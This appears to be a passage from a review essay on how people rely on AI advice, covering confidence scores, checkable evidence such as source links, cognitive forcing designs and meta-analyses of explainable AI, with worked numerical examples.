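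People rely more on an AI's verdict when it comes with a high certainty score, even if the score is unrelated to accuracy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, including one about whether windmills ever repay the energy used to build them. Participants could use the verdict or say that it needed more research. They used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty scores and 46.5 per cent of those with low scores. The researchers had selected the claims so that both kinds of verdict were right equally often, so relying more on the high-certainty ones brought no gain in accuracy.

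Designers should check that a confidence score separates right outputs from wrong ones before showing it to users. This is harder when users see several systems. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, teams that revised an answer based on the AI systems' confidence scores were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. A score of 90 per cent from one system did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another, so picking the higher score was not much better than choosing at random.

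Another approach is to describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura and colleagues gave their 418 participants one of five introductions to the skin lesion model. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth added a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the assessment of the same lesion.

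Only the demonstration had much effect. People who saw it rated individual assessments differently from people who saw no examples, but the two groups' scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ reliably after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Calibration differed significantly between the groups on three of six benchmarks when people rated trust, and on four of six when they estimated accuracy.

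Ventura and colleagues also found that the set of cases people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between their trust and the model's performance, much more than the introductions did. They take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the model's quality, but the figure could arise even if nobody did. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70, and the model is right on 60 per cent of the cases in one set and 87 per cent in another. The gap is then 10 points for everyone in the first group and 17 in the second, so the set of cases explains all the variation in the gap even though everyone's trust is the same.

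### Supplying evidence the user can check

Evidence lets users judge an output directly, without deciding whether the system deserves trust. It helps only if they look at it, which depends on how much work that takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes that people solved with an AI's help. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

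In an invented example, a worker earns 100 pence for each right answer, and each second of work costs 1 penny. The system is right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every output earns 80 pence on average. Solving the task alone takes 60 seconds and gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, which is worth 95 − 60 = 35 pence. Using the explanation to check the output leads to the right answer 98 per cent of the time, which is worth 48 pence if checking takes 50 seconds and 88 pence if it takes 10. The worker therefore does best to accept every output without checking in the first case, and to check in the second.

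Checking pays in this example only if it takes less than 18 seconds. If the system improves until it is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 3 seconds. The better a system becomes, the easier its errors must be to check, or sensible people will stop looking for them. (A higher penalty for errors has the opposite effect.)

Kim and colleagues tested a realistic case, in which answers came with links to sources. Without an explanation, the links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent. Adding an explanation made the drop smaller and the rise larger. At the rates in the table, people would get more answers right with sources alone if the model's accuracy were below about 57 per cent, and with both sources and an explanation if it were higher. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting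 a right one, sources alone are also better for more accurate models.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they clicked a link and 24.2 per cent of the time if they didn't. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. The links were also unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they were mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers. Links that are broken, invented or irrelevant could make an answer look reliable to the many people who don't open them. Even in this experiment, adding sources raised participants' confidence when the model was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

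Warren and colleagues removed most of the effort of checking the AI's verdict by placing two short documents on the same screen. Besides the documents, one group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty score. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
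|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in all three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones quite well, with a sensitivity of about 1 by the formula used earlier. The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance, but people given written reasons opened fewer documents, apparently because they treated the reasons as a summary. That saves time if the summary is accurate, but readers have to open the documents to check.

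The experiment can't show that the evidence caused these good results, because every group had it. In a pilot, people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the verdict, and added a five-minute limit per claim. They also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Outside an experiment, judging whether a document is reliable is often the hardest part of checking a claim. Some participants used shortcuts, such as trusting documents that contained statistics.

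The correlation of 0.425 that Sun reports between trust in the system and use of its advice comes from the same experiment. People who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more (0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Within each of the three groups, the paper gives negative correlations between trust and use of the AI's advice (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These are inconsistent with the positive overall correlation, since the groups used the advice about equally often. Their average is −0.29, which matches the overall correlation for evidence, so they probably describe use of the evidence instead.

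Gor and colleagues' tournaments suggest that evidence can also reduce underreliance. Quiz teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one round, one AI system gave the same answer as the team with 95 per cent confidence, while a second system gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence. The players preferred the second system's explanation because it cited the question's text, and they switched to that system's answer, which was right.

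These results are observational, so AI systems that cited clues may also have given better answers, or cited clues mainly on easier questions. Citations also may not always deserve the attention they get. Gor and colleagues tested which features of an explanation were associated with the answer being correct and which with people choosing it. The best signs of a correct answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Quotations and wording similar to the question's had more influence on people's choices. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked among the top six for both. A system might therefore win people over just as easily by copying phrases from the question without understanding it.

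### Making people think first

Designers can also keep the explanation and change the procedure to interrupt the habit of accepting the AI's advice, an approach called "cognitive forcing". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, showing the advice only on request, only after people had given their own answer, or only after a wait. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought (those with a high "need for cognition"). Kraft and colleagues' sleep study showed a similar conflict, since explanations helped with checking finished work but most participants preferred help from the start.

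Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations caused in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent, especially among people with a low need for cognition. A pause gives people time to think but no new information, and predicting violence may be so hard that extra thought helps little.

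Withholding information can also leave people without what they need to check an AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports another experiment in which people relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution.

Thinking first can also increase underreliance, because people keep more of their wrong answers as well as more of their right ones. Suppose the security guards from the earlier example have to commit to an answer first, and this makes them keep 20 more of every 100 right answers that the model contradicts, but also 5 more of every 100 wrong ones. In their test of 200 images, only the guards were right in 20 cases and only the model was right in 50. They would therefore gain 4 right answers and lose 2.5. If novices took the same test and were right in only 5 of those 70 disagreements, they would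 gain 1 and lose 3.25. Requiring an answer first therefore suits people who are often right when they disagree with the system.

In Gor and colleagues' study, teams always answered before seeing the AI's answers. They could hold firmly to a wrong answer, particularly when one of the two AI systems agreed with it. Some of the strongest teams underrelied on the AI the most. The study had no comparison condition in which players saw the AI's answers immediately, so it is unclear how much of this came from committing to an answer first.

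### Reviews of many experiments

Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments, provide little evidence that explanations generally improve decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with an AI's prediction and an explanation than with no help, but no better than with the prediction alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations did not significantly change this result.

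An average effect near zero can hide both helpful and harmful explanations, and reviews of medical studies suggest that both exist. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as a designer would want. But clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong, and wrong recommendations substantially reduced their performance. More experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than junior clinicians did, which may be appropriate, since juniors have more to gain from its help.

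*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies, out of 57, in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. One of them varied whether the recommendations were correct, and clinicians who were given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who were not. Three of the 11 still reported some overreliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

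*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues that also found mixed effects. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could increase trust, while confusing ones could reduce it or have no effect. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. The same caution applies to interviews about what clinicians want. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, staff in HIV care said they needed to know why the system had flagged a patient as high-risk before they could decide what to do. Such interviews are good evidence that clinicians will not use a system that gives no reasons, but weak evidence that the reasons will improve their decisions.

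### Whether explanations can calibrate trust

Tomsett and colleagues' 2020 proposal relies on explanations to help calibrate trust. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues reject the idea that explanations can do this. They list it as one of five false assumptions behind research on explainable AI, and propose that experts test and certify systems instead. Despite the paper's broad title, they object only to explanations that a second, simpler method produces after the fact for users of a complex model. They accept that such methods can help developers find faults, and their objection does not apply to models that people can understand directly.

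Their logical argument is that if a simple model matches the complex one completely and faithfully, people could have understood the complex one all along, and the explanation is unnecessary. If it doesn't match, the gap between them needs another explanation, which will have a gap of its own, and so on without end.

The second half of this argument is too strong, because an incomplete explanation can be useful even if no one explains what it leaves out. In the earlier example, the loan officer needed only one fact about the employment record to spot the mistake. That fact does have to be accurate, and here Afroogh and colleagues have a stronger case, since they cite many examples of popular methods misrepresenting the model.

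They also cite experimental evidence that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence, and that people handled wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In another study they cite, the accuracy of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested a biased model with and without explanations. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by about 2 points less with them, a difference that could easily be chance. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The explanations failed to protect clinicians from the biased model, which is a serious problem, but they did not reduce accuracy further.

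The results in favour of checkable evidence are compatible with much of what Afroogh and colleagues say. Kim and colleagues' sources and Warren and colleagues' documents helped people judge whether an answer was true. People could do this without believing an account of how the model had reached the answer, so it didn't matter whether such an account was faithful. Afroogh and colleagues also want users to question outputs, for example by asking why a recommendation might be wrong. The main disagreement is about who should do the checking. Afroogh and colleagues would leave most of it to experts who certify the system before anyone uses it.

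Certification can establish how often the security company's model is right at night, but not whether it is right about a particular dark image. A guard deciding whether to go outside needs information about that image, and an explanation might provide it by showing the region where the model detected a person. If the region contains a fox, the guard can reject the report at a glance. But if the model has overlooked someone, there is no region to show, and the guard would have to search the whole image.

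The fox example shows what the successful cases have in common. The explanation leads to something the user can check, checking takes less effort than doing the task from scratch, and the user knows enough to recognise a mistake. The user also needs a better option than accepting the output, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked. When one of these conditions is missing, an explanation mostly changes how readily people accept outputs, which can still be useful if they reject too many correct ones.

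Of these conditions, only the effort of checking has direct support, mostly from maze tasks, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied it within their experiments. The evidence for the others comes from comparing experiments that differed in their tasks, participants and models. Ventura and colleagues' preregistered study can't show whether they matter, because all its participants saw the same explanations. A direct test would give the same outputs to four groups of professionals, varying whether checks were easy or laborious and whether a colleague was available to consult, and record which outputs each group accepted.
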